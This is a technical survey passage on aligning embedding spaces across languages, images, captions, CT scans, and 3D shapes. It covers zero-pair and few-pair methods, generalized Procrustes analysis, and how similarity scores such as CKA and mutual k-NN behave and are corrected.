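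ConsensusAlign did poorly when fitted from scratch on two smaller collections of photographs with detailed captions, with FOSCTTM scores of 0.36 and 0.31. Reusing the rotation learned on COCO and refitting only the maps within each kind of data lowered both scores to about 0.015. Adding image encoders that disagreed with the rest made some fits fail until Yin and colleagues gave those encoders less weight. On radiology images and molecules, the method stayed at chance, for reasons the next section explains. It worked very well between English and Chinese. With five sentence encoders for each language, its Recall@1 was 89.5%, compared with 92.9% for a map fitted on true pairs.

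These results weaken a conclusion that Kordes and Dorent drew a month earlier. They tried three zero-pair methods, including Wasserstein Procrustes, on Flickr30k with a small DINOv2 image encoder and the MiniLM text encoder. All three did little better than chance, so they concluded that separately trained image and text encoders do not share enough structure to be aligned without pairs. Yin and colleagues later connected the same small image encoder to their finished rotation and got an average FOSCTTM of 0.009 with three other text encoders. So a good rotation exists for that image encoder, at least with stronger text models. The earlier failure may have come from the text encoder, the smaller collection or the search rather than a general lack of shared structure.

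## What goes wrong when the two spaces are built differently

ConsensusAlign connected image and text encoders on COCO without any known pairs, but performed at chance on radiology images and molecules. Failures like this have several possible causes, and each needs a different remedy. The two spaces may arrange the same items in different shapes, so that no rotation aligns them. One encoder may receive information that the other does not. Or both may encode the same facts, but along directions with so little variance that an algorithm without pairs cannot find them.

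### Word spaces with different shapes

MUSE and similar methods assume that the word vectors of two languages form nearly the same shape. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tested this by linking each word to its nearest neighbour and checking whether the resulting graphs were isomorphic, meaning that their links followed the same pattern. The graphs for the ten most frequent English nouns and their German translations were not isomorphic, although both sets of vectors were trained on Wikipedia text with the same settings. Of ten random samples of frequent English nouns with their Spanish translations, only one gave isomorphic graphs.

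A single word with a different nearest neighbour is enough to fail this test, so they also devised a graded measure. It starts from each graph's Laplacian, a matrix with each word's number of links on the diagonal and −1 wherever a link joins two words. The eigenvalues of this matrix summarize the structure of the graph, and the measure adds up the squared differences between the largest eigenvalues of the two graphs:

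Δ = Σ (λᵢ − λ′ᵢ)².

Δ is 0 when two graphs are isomorphic and grows as their structures diverge. The table compares Δ with Recall@1 for word translation. MUSE used no known pairs, while the Procrustes map used words spelled the same in both languages as anchors.

| Languages | Δ | MUSE | Procrustes on identical words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English–Spanish | 2.07 | 81.9% | 82.6% |
| English–Polish | 2.56 | 46.8% | 52.6% |
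| English–Turkish | 3.14 | 32.7% | 39.2% |
| English–Hungarian | 3.27 | 45.1% | 46.6% |
| Estonian–Finnish | 3.98 | 29.6% | 24.4% |
| English–Greek | 5.01 | 0.1% | 43.0% |
| English–Estonian | 6.61 | 0.0% | 31.5% |
| English–Finnish | 7.33 | 0.1% | 28.0% |

MUSE did worse as Δ rose, with a correlation of about 0.89 in magnitude. However, MUSE's scores of zero exaggerate the mismatch. Anchors that took no effort to collect gave 28% to 43% on the same three pairs, so a useful rotation existed that MUSE failed to find. With other random seeds, MUSE did about as well on these languages as on Turkish in roughly one run in ten. The scores with anchors are a better guide to how much the shapes differ, and they are still much lower than for Spanish.

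The training text and algorithm could matter as much as the language. MUSE scored close to zero even between English and Spanish when the two sets of vectors came from different kinds of text, such as parliamentary proceedings and medical documents. Its score also fell from 82% to 0% when the Spanish vectors were trained to predict a word from its neighbours instead of the neighbours from the word. Those Spanish vectors did about as well as the others on tests of word similarity within Spanish, so poor quality does not explain the failure. Cutting the vectors from 300 dimensions to 40 raised the score for Finnish from 0% to 15% and for Greek from 0% to 24%, but lowered it for Spanish from 82% to 50%. Søgaard and colleagues suspect that the longer vectors had overfitted to rare peculiarities of the harder languages.

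The same three researchers later asked how much of the mismatch comes from the languages themselves. In *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?*, Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020) found a correlation of 0.72 between the size of a language's Wikipedia and how well its vectors aligned with English. Languages unlike English often have small Wikipedias, so they trained Spanish vectors on small samples of text to separate the two effects. One sample had 50,000 sentences, about as many words as the Amharic or Yoruba Wikipedia. With little enough text, Spanish was as hard to align with English as Quechua.

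They then compared Spanish with Basque, controlling for the amount and topics of the text and reducing every word to its dictionary form. The gap between the two languages in mean reciprocal rank shrank from 0.291 to 0.129, so over half of it came from the training conditions. The rest may reflect differences between the languages. Under the same controls, Galician aligned about as well as Spanish, and Tamil about as well as Bengali.

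Training on more text does not always make alignment work without known translation pairs. When Søgaard and colleagues retrained the Finnish vectors on 1.7 billion words, MUSE, run without pairs, still scored 0%. Vulić and colleagues, by contrast, fitted their maps on 1,000 or 5,000 known translations.

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* gives newer evidence from whole language models. Its main experiments use nine small models from the Goldfish family, each trained on 1,000 megabytes of text in one language. All nine have the same architecture, so neither architecture nor the amount of text can explain differences between language pairs. The models processed translations of the same sentences, and centred kernel alignment (CKA) measured how similar their embeddings were. For true translations, CKA averaged 0.78 and ranged from 0.82 for English and German to 0.64 for Chinese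 and Arabic. For shuffled translations, it averaged 0.17.

Syntactic distance was the best single predictor of the fit, with a correlation of −0.64 across the 36 pairs. The models' error in predicting text came second, at −0.43. These results support both earlier explanations, that better-trained models align more closely and that related languages still align more closely than distant ones when the training is equal.

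These differences in shape did little harm when anchors were available. An orthogonal map fitted on about 4,000 translated sentences reached a Recall@1 of 88.7% on about 1,000 others, averaged over all pairs, compared with 81.4% for an affine map and 80.9% for a small neural network. The affine map and the network came closer to the target vectors in squared distance, so the spaces differed by more than a rotation. But, as with the movie recommenders, preserving the angles mattered more than a closer fit.

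The rotation also transferred facts. The researchers took the English model's internal vectors for a country name, rotated them and inserted them into the German model while it completed a sentence about another country's capital. In 85% of 870 trials, this raised the probability of the first country's capital. Random vectors did so about half the time, and the German model's own vectors for the first country did so 98% of the time. The paper describes this as flipping the prediction, but any rise in the probability counted as a success.

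### What a caption leaves out

A sentence and its translation carry nearly the same information, but a caption describes only part of a photograph, and five people captioning the same photograph will mention different parts. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, treats each caption as a noisy observation of a scene. A caption's embedding is then the average embedding of all captions people might write for the scene plus a deviation specific to that caption.

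Let B be the covariance matrix of the scene averages and W that of the deviations. If captions of the same scene deviate independently, averaging r of them leaves B unchanged and shrinks W to W/r. The CKA between the photographs and the averaged captions is then

CKA(r) = CKA* × A(r), with A(r) = ‖B‖ / ‖B + W/r‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA* is the corrected score, the value that the CKA would approach with endless captions. A(r), the reliability, is at most 1. If the deviations have the same covariance as the scene averages, for example, the reliability is 0.5 with one caption and 0.83 with five.

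Two captions of each scene are enough to estimate everything in the formula. They have only the scene in common, so their cross-covariance estimates B. Kutlu tested this on 5,000 video clips with 20 captions each. The curve predicted from two captions matched the CKA measured with 6, 12 and 18 other captions to within 0.004 on average. On COCO the average error was between 0.009 and 0.014, but its upper confidence limit exceeded the tolerance set in advance, so the corrected scores there are less certain.

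The table compares DINOv2-g, an image encoder, with four text models on 3,200 COCO photographs. For reference, the closest image encoder from another family had a CKA of 0.679 with DINOv2-g. The last two columns show how far each text model's corrected score falls below this value and below the equivalent value for the video clips, 0.684.

| Text model | CKA, one caption | CKA, average of five | Corrected CKA | Shortfall, COCO | Shortfall, video |
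| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.407 | 0.618 | 0.672 | 0.007 | 0.139 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.283 | 0.549 | 0.642 | 0.036 | 0.160 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | 0.190 | 0.428 | 0.547 | 0.132 | 0.335 |
| MiniLM | 0.517 | 0.622 | 0.650 | 0.029 | 0.168 |

With one caption per scene, the small sentence encoder MiniLM matches an image model much better than the three language models with about seven billion parameters do, but most of that lead disappears after the correction. MiniLM gives different captions of one scene similar vectors, with a reliability of 0.80, compared with 0.61 for Pythia-6.9B and 0.35 for BLOOM-7B1, so the raw score partly measures how little a text model reacts to wording. The correction also reverses the trend with model size in the Pythia family, where the raw score on COCO fell from 0.438 to 0.407 as the models grew, while the corrected score rose slightly.

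The average shortfall of the three large models on COCO was 0.058, with an interval from 0.045 to 0.072. Kutlu had decided beforehand to count only a shortfall clearly above 0.05 as a real gap, so the test was inconclusive. Pythia almost matched the reference, while BLOOM accounted for most of the average shortfall. Part of BLOOM's shortfall comes from the experiment's use of the last layer. On a separate set of photographs, its corrected score was 0.556 at that layer and 0.650 four layers earlier.

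The reference CKA of 0.679 is itself far below the maximum of 1. One family of image encoders, the masked autoencoders, had a CKA of only about 0.12 with DINOv2-g, even though they received the same photographs. Encoders of the same kind of data can therefore differ more from each other than a good text model differs from an image model.

The correction accounts for random differences between captions but not for information that nearly all captions omit. If hardly anyone mentions the colour of the wall behind a dog, that colour is missing from the scene average too, so the correction cannot account for it. The remaining shortfall therefore reflects both omitted information and differences in geometry. It also depends on the instructions given to the caption writers, which may be one reason it is larger for video.

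When fitting a map, it is worth averaging several captions per anchor where they exist, because this should raise the correlations between the two spaces and so reduce the number of pairs CCA needs. For Pythia-6.9B on COCO, averaging five captions instead of using one also raised the share of ten nearest neighbours common to the image and text embeddings from 0.12 to 0.21. A search still uses only the user's single sentence, though, so the single-caption score is closer to what the user will experience.

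### A shared subspace with little variance

Zero-pair alignment fails on radiology scans and reports, even though the reports describe the scans in detail. Sun and colleagues investigated why, using the zero-pair method from *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* on five collections: COCO, Flickr30k, Clotho (environmental sounds with captions), IU X-ray (chest radiographs with reports) and CT-RATE (chest CT scans with reports). On CT-RATE, all 56 combinations of a scan encoder and a text model had a FOSCTTM between 0.440 and 0.536, around the chance level of 0.5. On COCO, the encoders from the original paper reached 0.012.

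Missing information cannot explain the failure on CT, because the scan and report embeddings are strongly correlated along some directions. On patients outside the estimation set, the two strongest pairs of canonical directions had correlations of 0.87 and 0.73. But these directions hold little of the variance. The variance share, which is the fraction of a space's total variance that lies in the shared subspace, was between 0.5% and 10.5% for the image side of CT-RATE, depending on the encoders.

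This does not affect CCA, because it whitens both spaces first. A zero-pair method compares distances, and the average squared distance between two items is twice the total variance. If shared variation makes up 5% of the variance, then 95% of that squared distance comes from private variation, meaning differences between scans that the reports do not track. The method then searches for a match between the private variation of the two spaces, although the two are unrelated.

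If the embeddings are unit vectors and the shared directions hold fractions ηx and ηy of the variance in the two spaces, the shared directions can lower the average squared distance between images and their matched texts by at most 2√(ηx ηy), and the private directions by up to 2√((1 − ηx)(1 − ηy)). In the final pair of CT encoders, these fractions were 8% for the scans and 7% for the reports, so the limits are 0.15 for the shared directions and 1.85 for the private ones. A wrong rotation that happens to pair private directions of similar variance can easily give a lower average distance than the right one.

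To test whether the small share causes the failure, Sun and colleagues changed it and kept everything else nearly fixed. They found the shared directions with CCA on known pairs, then stretched each embedding along those directions by a factor β:

x̃ = x + (β − 1)UUᵀ(x − x̄).

Here the columns of U span the shared subspace, and x̄ is the mean embedding. Stretching is an invertible linear map, so it leaves the canonical correlations unchanged, but it changes the shared subspace's share of the variance from η to β²η/(β²η + 1 − η). With β = 8, a share of 5% becomes 77%. The table shows the effect on FOSCTTM after correcting mirrored maps.

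| Collection | Variance share of the images or sounds | Original FOSCTTM, average (best) | Stretched eight-fold, average (best) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COCO | 19–45% | 0.43 (0.29) | – |
| Flickr30k | 15–38% | 0.49 (0.46) | 0.23 (0.07) |
| Clotho | 5–28% | 0.48 (0.28) | 0.28 (0.07) |
| IU X-ray | 2–3.5% | 0.49 (0.45) | 0.39 (0.33) |
| CT-RATE | 0.5–10.5% | 0.49 (0.44) | 0.32 (0.30) |

Stretching the shared directions eight-fold moved all 23 combinations tested in the other four collections closer to a correct match. On COCO, with a range of factors up to 32, the best FOSCTTM for each of the four combinations was between 0.017 and 0.303. In the reverse test, on the one COCO combination that had clearly aligned, shrinking the shared directions to a quarter raised FOSCTTM from 0.293 to 0.488, almost exactly chance. The top correlation barely moved, from 0.94 to 0.93. Shrinking random directions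 with the same total variance raised FOSCTTM only to 0.395.

This is good evidence that the variance share matters, with some qualifications. An average FOSCTTM of 0.39 on radiographs is better than chance but useless for search, and even the best results, at 0.07, would fail the 0.05 cut-off of Yin and colleagues. In the reverse test on Clotho, shrinking random directions did about as much damage as shrinking the shared ones. The contrast between COCO and the other datasets is also weaker with the encoders that Sun and colleagues chose themselves. Three of the four COCO combinations stayed near chance, while one Clotho combination aligned, with a FOSCTTM of 0.28.

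No exact threshold separates success from failure. In tests that stretched or shrank the shared directions by various amounts, every result with a share below 5% was at chance, and 102 of 105 results with a share above 50% were better than chance. Between about 15% and 45%, the outcome varied. Alignment failed on Flickr30k at 38% and succeeded on COCO at 45%. Maps that Yin and colleagues learned on COCO without pairs found the right Flickr30k caption 22% of the time, so a moderate share makes the right rotation harder to find but doesn't rule it out.

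The stretch is useful only as an experiment, because finding the shared directions took about 2,000 known pairs on CT. Whitening needs no pairs, but it left CT at chance and broke the alignment on COCO when the spaces kept 64 or more dimensions. It gives every direction equal variance, which amplifies the private directions along with the shared ones, and nothing within one space distinguishes the two. A small variance share probably also explains why ConsensusAlign failed on radiology images. None of these studies measured the share for molecules, so the cause there is unknown.

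### Mirrored maps

Even after the stretch, some maps found the right subspace but gave reversed answers. In one CT experiment, the maps from all five runs captured between 69% and 77% of the shared subspace, up from about 4%. Two runs predicted the 18 medical findings with AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.69. The other three scored between 0.30 and 0.33, well below the 0.5 of random guessing, because their maps had the main shared direction backwards. Scans with large effusions (fluid around the lungs) therefore landed near reports that mentioned none.

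A reflection leaves the distances and covariances within each space unchanged, so only asymmetry in the data can reveal it. Suppose four scans have centred scores of −3, −1, 1 and 3 along a shared direction, and their reports have the same scores. Flipping the signs of the scans' scores gives the same four numbers, so the right map and its mirror image fit equally well. If instead three patients are healthy and one is very ill, with scores of −1, −1, −1 and 3, flipping the signs gives 1, 1, 1 and −3, which no longer match the reports' scores.

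The Gromov–Wasserstein loss quantifies this clue. It matches each mapped image to one report, compares the distance between every two images with the distance between their matched reports, and averages the squared differences. In the example with one ill patient, the right map has a loss of 0. Under the mirrored map, the closest match pairs the ill patient's scan, now at −3, with a healthy patient's report at −1, and a healthy patient's scan with the report at 3. The distances then differ, and the loss is 8.

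Sun and colleagues used this to correct mirrored maps without known pairs.

1. Fit a map with the zero-pair method.
2. Find the ten directions along which the mapped images vary most.
3. For each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways of reversing some of these directions, match the images to the reports one to one.
4. Keep the version with the lowest Gromov–Wasserstein loss.

With the final pair of CT encoders, all three runs were mirrored after the stretch, and the correction raised their average AUROC from 0.35 to 0.69. Another experiment tested whether the correction works because of skewness, the asymmetry of a distribution. For a random half of the patients, both the scan and the report embeddings were reflected through the mean, which makes the distributions symmetric but hardly changes the correlations. The correction then fixed one of three mirrored runs, compared with four of four before.

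These numbers are small, and the method fixed all three mirrored runs on the chest radiographs but only one of twelve on Clotho and none of three on Flickr30k. For all three collections, the FOSCTTM figures in the table above use signs chosen with known pairs.

### What a few hundred pairs recover

Known pairs solve both problems, since the cross-covariance of the anchors identifies the shared directions and their signs. Sun and colleagues' method, LightAlign, combines the ridge map between their final pair of encoders with the report classifier. The table compares it with models trained jointly on scans and reports. LightAlign used the CT-RATE map unchanged on RAD-ChestCT, a collection from another hospital.

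| Method | Scan–report pairs | AUROC, CT-RATE | AUROC, RAD-ChestCT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CT-CLIP | about 20,000 patients | 0.733 | 0.629 |
| COLIPRI | CT-RATE, plus scans without reports | 0.816 | 0.730 |
| LightAlign | 100 | 0.727 | 0.636 |
| LightAlign | 200 | 0.754 | 0.658 |
| LightAlign | 400 | 0.782 | 0.674 |
| LightAlign | 5,994 | 0.824 | 0.724 |

With 200 pairs, LightAlign's ridge map beat CT-CLIP, which had trained on about a hundred times as many patients. LightAlign still led by 0.641 to 0.595 after each patient's average score across the findings was removed, so its lead did not come only from ranking patients by how ill they were overall.

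The comparison depends on the classifier, which learned from labels extracted from the reports. When both models compared each scan with two sentences per finding instead of using the classifier, LightAlign needed about 800 pairs to match CT-CLIP and never clearly passed it. However, the classifier does not help every model. Training it on CT-CLIP's own text embeddings lowered CT-CLIP's score to 0.682.

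Much of LightAlign's performance comes from its scan encoder, VoxelFM, which had already trained on the CT-RATE training scans, though without their reports. A classifier trained directly on VoxelFM's embeddings of 200 scans, with labels from their reports, reached 0.735, about the same as CT-CLIP. LightAlign reached 0.759 with the same 200 scans and reports. With all 5,994 patients, the direct classifier and LightAlign both scored 0.824. Models trained with labels for the findings scored higher, up to 0.871.

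Measurements of anatomy can replace some of the pairs. Sun and colleagues used a separate segmentation program to measure the fluid around the lungs, the fluid around the heart, the number of lung nodules and the size of the heart relative to the lungs in each scan. They scored the same findings in unrelated patients' reports, matched scans to reports with similar values, and fitted a ridge map on these artificial pairs. With VoxelFM, the map reached an AUROC of 0.67 when scored with sentences, close to the 0.70 from 100 true pairs. Random artificial pairs gave 0.43.

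Joint training still performed better on chest radiographs. Sun and colleagues fitted the ridge map on radiographs and reports from the CheXpert collection and tested it on five findings in 500 studies.

| Method | Image–report pairs | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-pair alignment | 0 | 0.502 |
| Ridge map | 200 | 0.717 |
| Ridge map | 1,600 | 0.815 |
| Ridge map | 19,858 | 0.862 |
| Ridge map | 124,769 | 0.876 |
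| CheXzero, ten models combined | 377,000 | 0.889 |
| KAD | 377,000 | 0.905 |
| CARZero | not stated | 0.923 |

The ridge map scored within 0.03 of CheXzero with about 5% as many pairs. But it had an advantage because its pairs came from the same collection as the test data, while the other models were trained on MIMIC-CXR. Increasing the number of pairs from 19,858 to 124,769 raised the score by only 0.014, so more pairs alone would probably not close the rest of the gap between frozen encoders and joint training.

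Embedding spaces for 3D shapes and text also have little visible in common. In *Escaping Plato's Cave: Towards the Alignment of 3D and Text Latent Spaces*, Hadgi, Moschella and colleagues (2025) trained three encoders on 3D objects alone. The highest CKA between any of them and a text encoder was 0.12, compared with the 0.30 to 0.48 that Huh and colleagues had reported for image and text models. An affine map fitted on 30,000 captioned objects therefore did poorly. Hadgi and colleagues got better results by fitting the map only between the 50 most correlated CCA directions, a two-step method that Sun and colleagues later tried on CT scans.

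The table shows the share of correct matches when 500 objects were matched one to one with their 500 captions. OpenShape is a 3D encoder trained to align with CLIP's embeddings, and CLIP's text encoder is one of the two in the table.

| 3D encoder | CLIP text, full spaces | CLIP text, 50 directions | BERT, full spaces | BERT, 50 directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointBERT | 15.8% | 30.8% | 6.4% | 15.6% |
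| SparseConv | 11.0% | 21.4% | 4.2% | 15.8% |
| PointNet | 18.4% | 25.2% | 9.6% | 16.6% |
| OpenShape | – | 67.6% | – | 45.0% |

Keeping only the shared directions raised every score for the encoders trained on shapes alone, and most scores roughly doubled or more. Searches within the 3D space suggest that the discarded directions had contained geometric information, which dominated distances in the full space even though the encoders had also learned some meaning. In the full space, the nearest object to a computer chip was a stack of squares, which resembles it only in shape. In the 50 shared directions, the nearest objects to a sheep were other animals.

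The gains were smaller and less regular for search, where the right object for a caption has to rank in the top five. With BERT, SparseConv's score fell from 16.2% to 15.0%. Adding anchors stopped helping beyond a certain number, which Hadgi and colleagues attribute to the fixed limit of 50 directions. A bigger encoder did not help either, since the simple PointNet did about as well as the other two. The best top-five score for any 3D encoder trained without text was 60%, from PointBERT with CLIP's text encoder and a different matching method. OpenShape reached 94% with the same text encoder and no map.

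## Choosing a method and testing two encoders beforehand

In the tests with 3D shapes, changing the encoder made a bigger difference than changing the map, so it is worth comparing candidate encoders with one of several easily computed scores before collecting many pairs. The best map depends largely on how the aligned spaces will be used. The clearest comparison of maps by use is in *Multi-Way Representation Alignment*, where Akshit Achara and colleagues align three or more models at once.

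### One common frame for many models

Connecting every pair among ten models takes 45 Procrustes maps, and adding an eleventh model takes ten more. The maps are also inconsistent with each other. Suppose the best rotations in two dimensions are 90 degrees from model 1 to model 2, 40 degrees from model 2 to model 3, and 124 degrees from model 1 to model 3. Going through model 2 then rotates a vector by 130 degrees, 6 more than the direct map. This happens because each rotation is fitted only to its own pair.

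Generalized Procrustes analysis (GPA) avoids this by rotating every model into one common frame. With the anchors of model m as the columns of Xₘ, it looks for rotations or reflections Qₘ and a consensus U that minimize

Σ ‖QₘXₘ − U‖².

1. Centre the spaces, and pad the shorter vectors with zeros so that all have the same length.
2. Set U to the average of the rotated anchors QₘXₘ over all models.
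3. Refit each Qₘ as the ordinary Procrustes map from Xₘ to U.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rotations stop changing.

*Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) uses the same procedure and notes that it converges only to a local minimum. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) also scales each model's embeddings to the same overall size, so that no model dominates the average.

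To translate an item from model n to model m, rotate it into the frame with Qₙ and out again with Qₘᵀ. A detour through model k changes nothing, because QₖQₖᵀ is the identity:

QₘᵀQₖQₖᵀQₙ = QₘᵀQₙ.

In the example, if the three fits are equally tight, the frame spreads the 6 degrees evenly and uses turns of 88, 38 and 126 degrees. Each of these fits the anchors slightly worse than the separately fitted rotation does. Because the separate rotation is the best possible on the anchors, any gain in accuracy can only appear on new items.

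Achara and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100 after replacing 85% of the training photographs with black-and-white outlines. A rotation fitted directly between these two models stitched them together poorly, as measured on ordinary photographs. They then added models trained on normal photographs, refitting the shared frame each time, and stitching between the original two improved steadily as the set grew. Each weak model was now aligned to an average of many models, in which individual peculiarities partly cancel, rather than to the other weak model.

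This works only if the added models agree with one another. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) compared GPA's common frame with pairwise maps on five language models. Between a quarter and three quarters of the way through the networks, the pairwise maps found the right match 56% to 67% of the time, compared with 26% to 40% for the common frame. The frame did better at the final layer, where the models had converged. It also did better at the embedding layer, but the paper attributes this to words shared by the test inputs.

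A common frame is also easy to extend. Achara and colleagues added a new image model to four existing sets of three or five models. Refitting the whole frame gave the best average stitching accuracy. Keeping the frame fixed and fitting one rotation for the new model was slightly more accurate than fitting a separate map to every existing model.

### Preserving distances or maximizing agreement

Generalized Procrustes analysis preserves all distances and angles within each model's embedding space, so it should suit stitching and probing (training a linear classifier on embeddings to see what they contain). Retrieval can benefit from a map that suppresses features specific to one model, even if the map distorts that model's space.

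Generalized CCA (GCCA) whitens each of the M spaces, then finds one linear projection per space to minimize the total squared distance between each anchor's projections from different spaces. A constraint on the size of the projections stops them from all shrinking to zero. The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues of a block matrix give the projections. Each diagonal block of this matrix is (M − 1) times the identity, and each off-diagonal block is minus the whitened cross-covariance of two spaces. For two spaces, those eigenvalues are 1 minus the canonical correlations, so the method reduces to ordinary CCA.

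Achara and colleagues also propose a compromise, geometry-corrected Procrustes alignment (GCPA). It scales all vectors in the GPA frame to length one, then averages each anchor's vectors across models to get a consensus direction. A small neural network, shared by all the models, learns to move each vector toward its consensus direction, with a penalty for moving it beyond a set tolerance. After training, the network can correct a new item's vector from one model without the other models' vectors.

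Moving toward the consensus also brings the models closer to each other. If an item's M unit vectors have a sum of length s, their average cosine similarity to the consensus is s/M and their pairwise cosines sum to (s² − M)/2, so both rise with s. For three models and s = 2.4, the average cosine is 0.8 with the consensus and 0.46 between pairs of models.

The researchers tested retrieval on transcripts of TED talks in up to ten languages, each with its own encoder. The table gives Recall@1 for finding a sentence's translation, averaged over all directed pairs of languages, with the worst pair in brackets.

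| Method | 3 languages | 5 languages | 10 languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate Procrustes maps | 57.1% (46.8%) | 47.1% (30.3%) | 43.0% (23.0%) |
| GPA | 57.2% (46.9%) | 47.4% (30.8%) | 43.3% (23.6%) |
| GCCA | 62.8% (50.9%) | 53.1% (36.6%) | 48.7% (28.8%) |
| GCPA | 63.7% (53.2%) | 55.3% (41.9%) | 50.3% (31.4%) |

GPA was barely better than separate maps, so its benefit here is consistency rather than accuracy. GCCA gained about five points, and GCPA a little more, mostly on the hardest pairs. The order was the same for recognizing a person across four cameras, with each camera treated as a separate space. On photographs with written and spoken captions, GCPA raised Recall@1 from speech to DINOv2 images from about 15% to 29%. When Achara and colleagues created bad anchors by shuffling 75% of the training sentences in three languages, GCCA lost more accuracy than GCPA, and GPA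 lost slightly less than either.

The clustering test is of limited use for comparing the alignment methods. Ten encoders embedded short commands to a voice assistant, and an algorithm grouped each encoder's vectors separately into intents such as setting an alarm. The adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for random groups and 1 for perfect ones, was 0.198 both for the original vectors and after GPA, 0.194 after GCCA and 0.300 after GCPA. GPA could not have changed the score because it rotates each encoder's vectors together, which preserves the distances that the clustering uses. GCPA did improve the clustering, probably because it trains on the average of ten encoders.

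There is less evidence for the other half of the trade-off, that maximizing agreement harms stitching. Achara and colleagues left GCCA out of their stitching tests. In the test with the weak pair, GCPA was unstable when the frame contained few models, because a poor consensus pulls vectors in the wrong direction. With enough good models it overtook GPA, even though it distorts the space. The correction also reduces consistency, because the network is not a rotation and translations through the frame no longer cancel exactly. For stitching, a rotation is the safe default, and a corrected frame is worth trying when many good models are available.

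### Three scores to compute before fitting

A score that compares two frozen encoders needs a set of matching items, but far fewer than a full alignment. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) asks whether the two spaces have the same pattern of dot products. With centred anchors,

CKA = ‖YXᵀ‖² / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖).

CKA ranges from 0 to 1 and ignores rotation and uniform scaling. The four anchors of spaces A and B have a CKA of 1. For A and C the numerator is 100 and the denominator 162, so the CKA is 0.62, although a linear map connects the two spaces exactly. CKA therefore understates how well ridge regression or CCA can align two spaces. It is also low when the shared directions hold little of the variance, as with CT scans. CKA can be misleadingly high if both models separate the same two large groups of items, because that separation can dominate the score even when the arrangement inside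 each group is unrelated.

Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap (mutual k-NN) lists each item's k nearest neighbours in each space, computes the share of neighbours common to both lists, and averages this share over all items. For the test item in A and C, the overlap is 0 with k = 1, because its nearest neighbour changes from anchor 1 to anchor 2. With k = 2 it is 1, because the same two anchors are nearest in both spaces. The score ignores the distances themselves. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that warping all distances by the same increasing function leaves every list of neighbours unchanged but can lower CKA. A perfect overlap therefore does not guarantee that a rotation will fit.

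Held-out canonical correlations are found by fitting CCA on part of a pilot sample and measuring the correlations on the rest. With 200 pairs, one might reduce both spaces to a few principal components, fit on 150 pairs and test on 50. For unrelated spaces, the held-out correlations scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.14, however high they were on the 150. Unlike CKA and mutual k-NN, this test is unaffected by stretching. It misses weak shared directions because a small pilot cannot estimate them, and it does not measure how many items the shared directions can tell apart. For example, two strong shared directions may sort patients by how ill they are without identifying anyone's report.

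### Scores that rise by chance

CKA is well above zero for unrelated spaces when the sample is small. Shi and colleagues give its exact average over all ways of shuffling the pairs. Take the variances along a space's principal directions, square their sum, and divide by the sum of their squares. This participation ratio, written PR, is roughly the number of directions that carry the variance. The average CKA after shuffling n pairs is

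√(PRₓ PRᵧ) / (n − 1).

For the anchors of A and C, the ratios are 1.47 and 1.74. Shuffled pairs therefore average a CKA of 0.53, so the measured 0.62 is hardly any evidence that the spaces are related. If two encoders both have a ratio of 100, chance alone gives a CKA of about 0.10 with 1,024 pairs and 0.50 with 200. The chance level for mutual k-NN is k/(n − 1) whatever the dimension, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 items. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) cites earlier work showing that measuring only some of a network's units also distorts CKA and SVCCA.

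Searching for the best layers inflates scores further. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score, which gives deeper models more chances of a high one. Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by repeating the whole search on each of 200 shuffles. They take the 95th percentile τ of the resulting scores and report (score − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if the score is below τ. Across 204 pairs of image and language models, the correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and lowered the correlation for a Procrustes-based similarity score from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for mutual k-NN stayed near 0.85.

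Shi and colleagues reply that the correction can create or reverse a trend, because the highest score and the highest chance level may come from different layers. Suppose a small model's best layer scores 0.40 and its highest chance level is 0.10, while a larger model's figures are 0.50 and 0.35. The corrected scores are 0.33 and 0.23, so the larger model now looks worse, even if its 0.50 came from a layer where chance was low. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correction changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When the layers were fixed in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the trend kept its sign. Shi and colleagues therefore consider it an open question whether the overall shapes of the spaces converge. When choosing encoders, it is better to fix the layers first and subtract the chance level for those layers. A debiased version of CKA, which averages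 zero over shuffled pairs, does the subtraction automatically.

Mutual k-NN depends on the size of the test set in a different way. Shi and colleagues discuss a 2026 study by Koepke and colleagues, who found that the overlap between image and text models collapses on large collections if k stays at 10. With more items, the ten nearest neighbours lie closer, so the score depends on finer distinctions. The overlap stayed nearly stable when k grew in proportion to the number of items. Scores are therefore comparable only on the same items with the same k. An overlap measured on 1,000 items is also a poor guide to whether a search among a million will find the exact match.

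### Do the scores predict retrieval?

Roschmann and colleagues measured the mutual k-NN overlap between frozen image and text encoders, then aligned each pair with SOTAlign. Across the pairs, this overlap had a correlation of 0.95 with Recall@1 on COCO. Including two much weaker encoders, ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, widened the range of results, which tends to raise a correlation. The six pairs of strong encoders all reached a Recall@1 between 19% and 30%, so the finding is better evidence that mutual k-NN can rule out poor encoders than that it can rank good ones.

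Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić (2026), in *To Align or Not To Align*, built a fuller test called COMPASS, which multiplies two numbers computed on 1,024 captioned web images before any alignment. The "ease" of a pair is the mutual k-NN between its image encoder and its text encoder, with k = 10. The "ceiling" is the image encoder's average overlap with a library of text encoders, and is meant to capture how much agreement the image encoder's type of training allows. The reasoning is that encoders trained toward different ideas of which items are similar cannot fully share their neighbours, however long they train.

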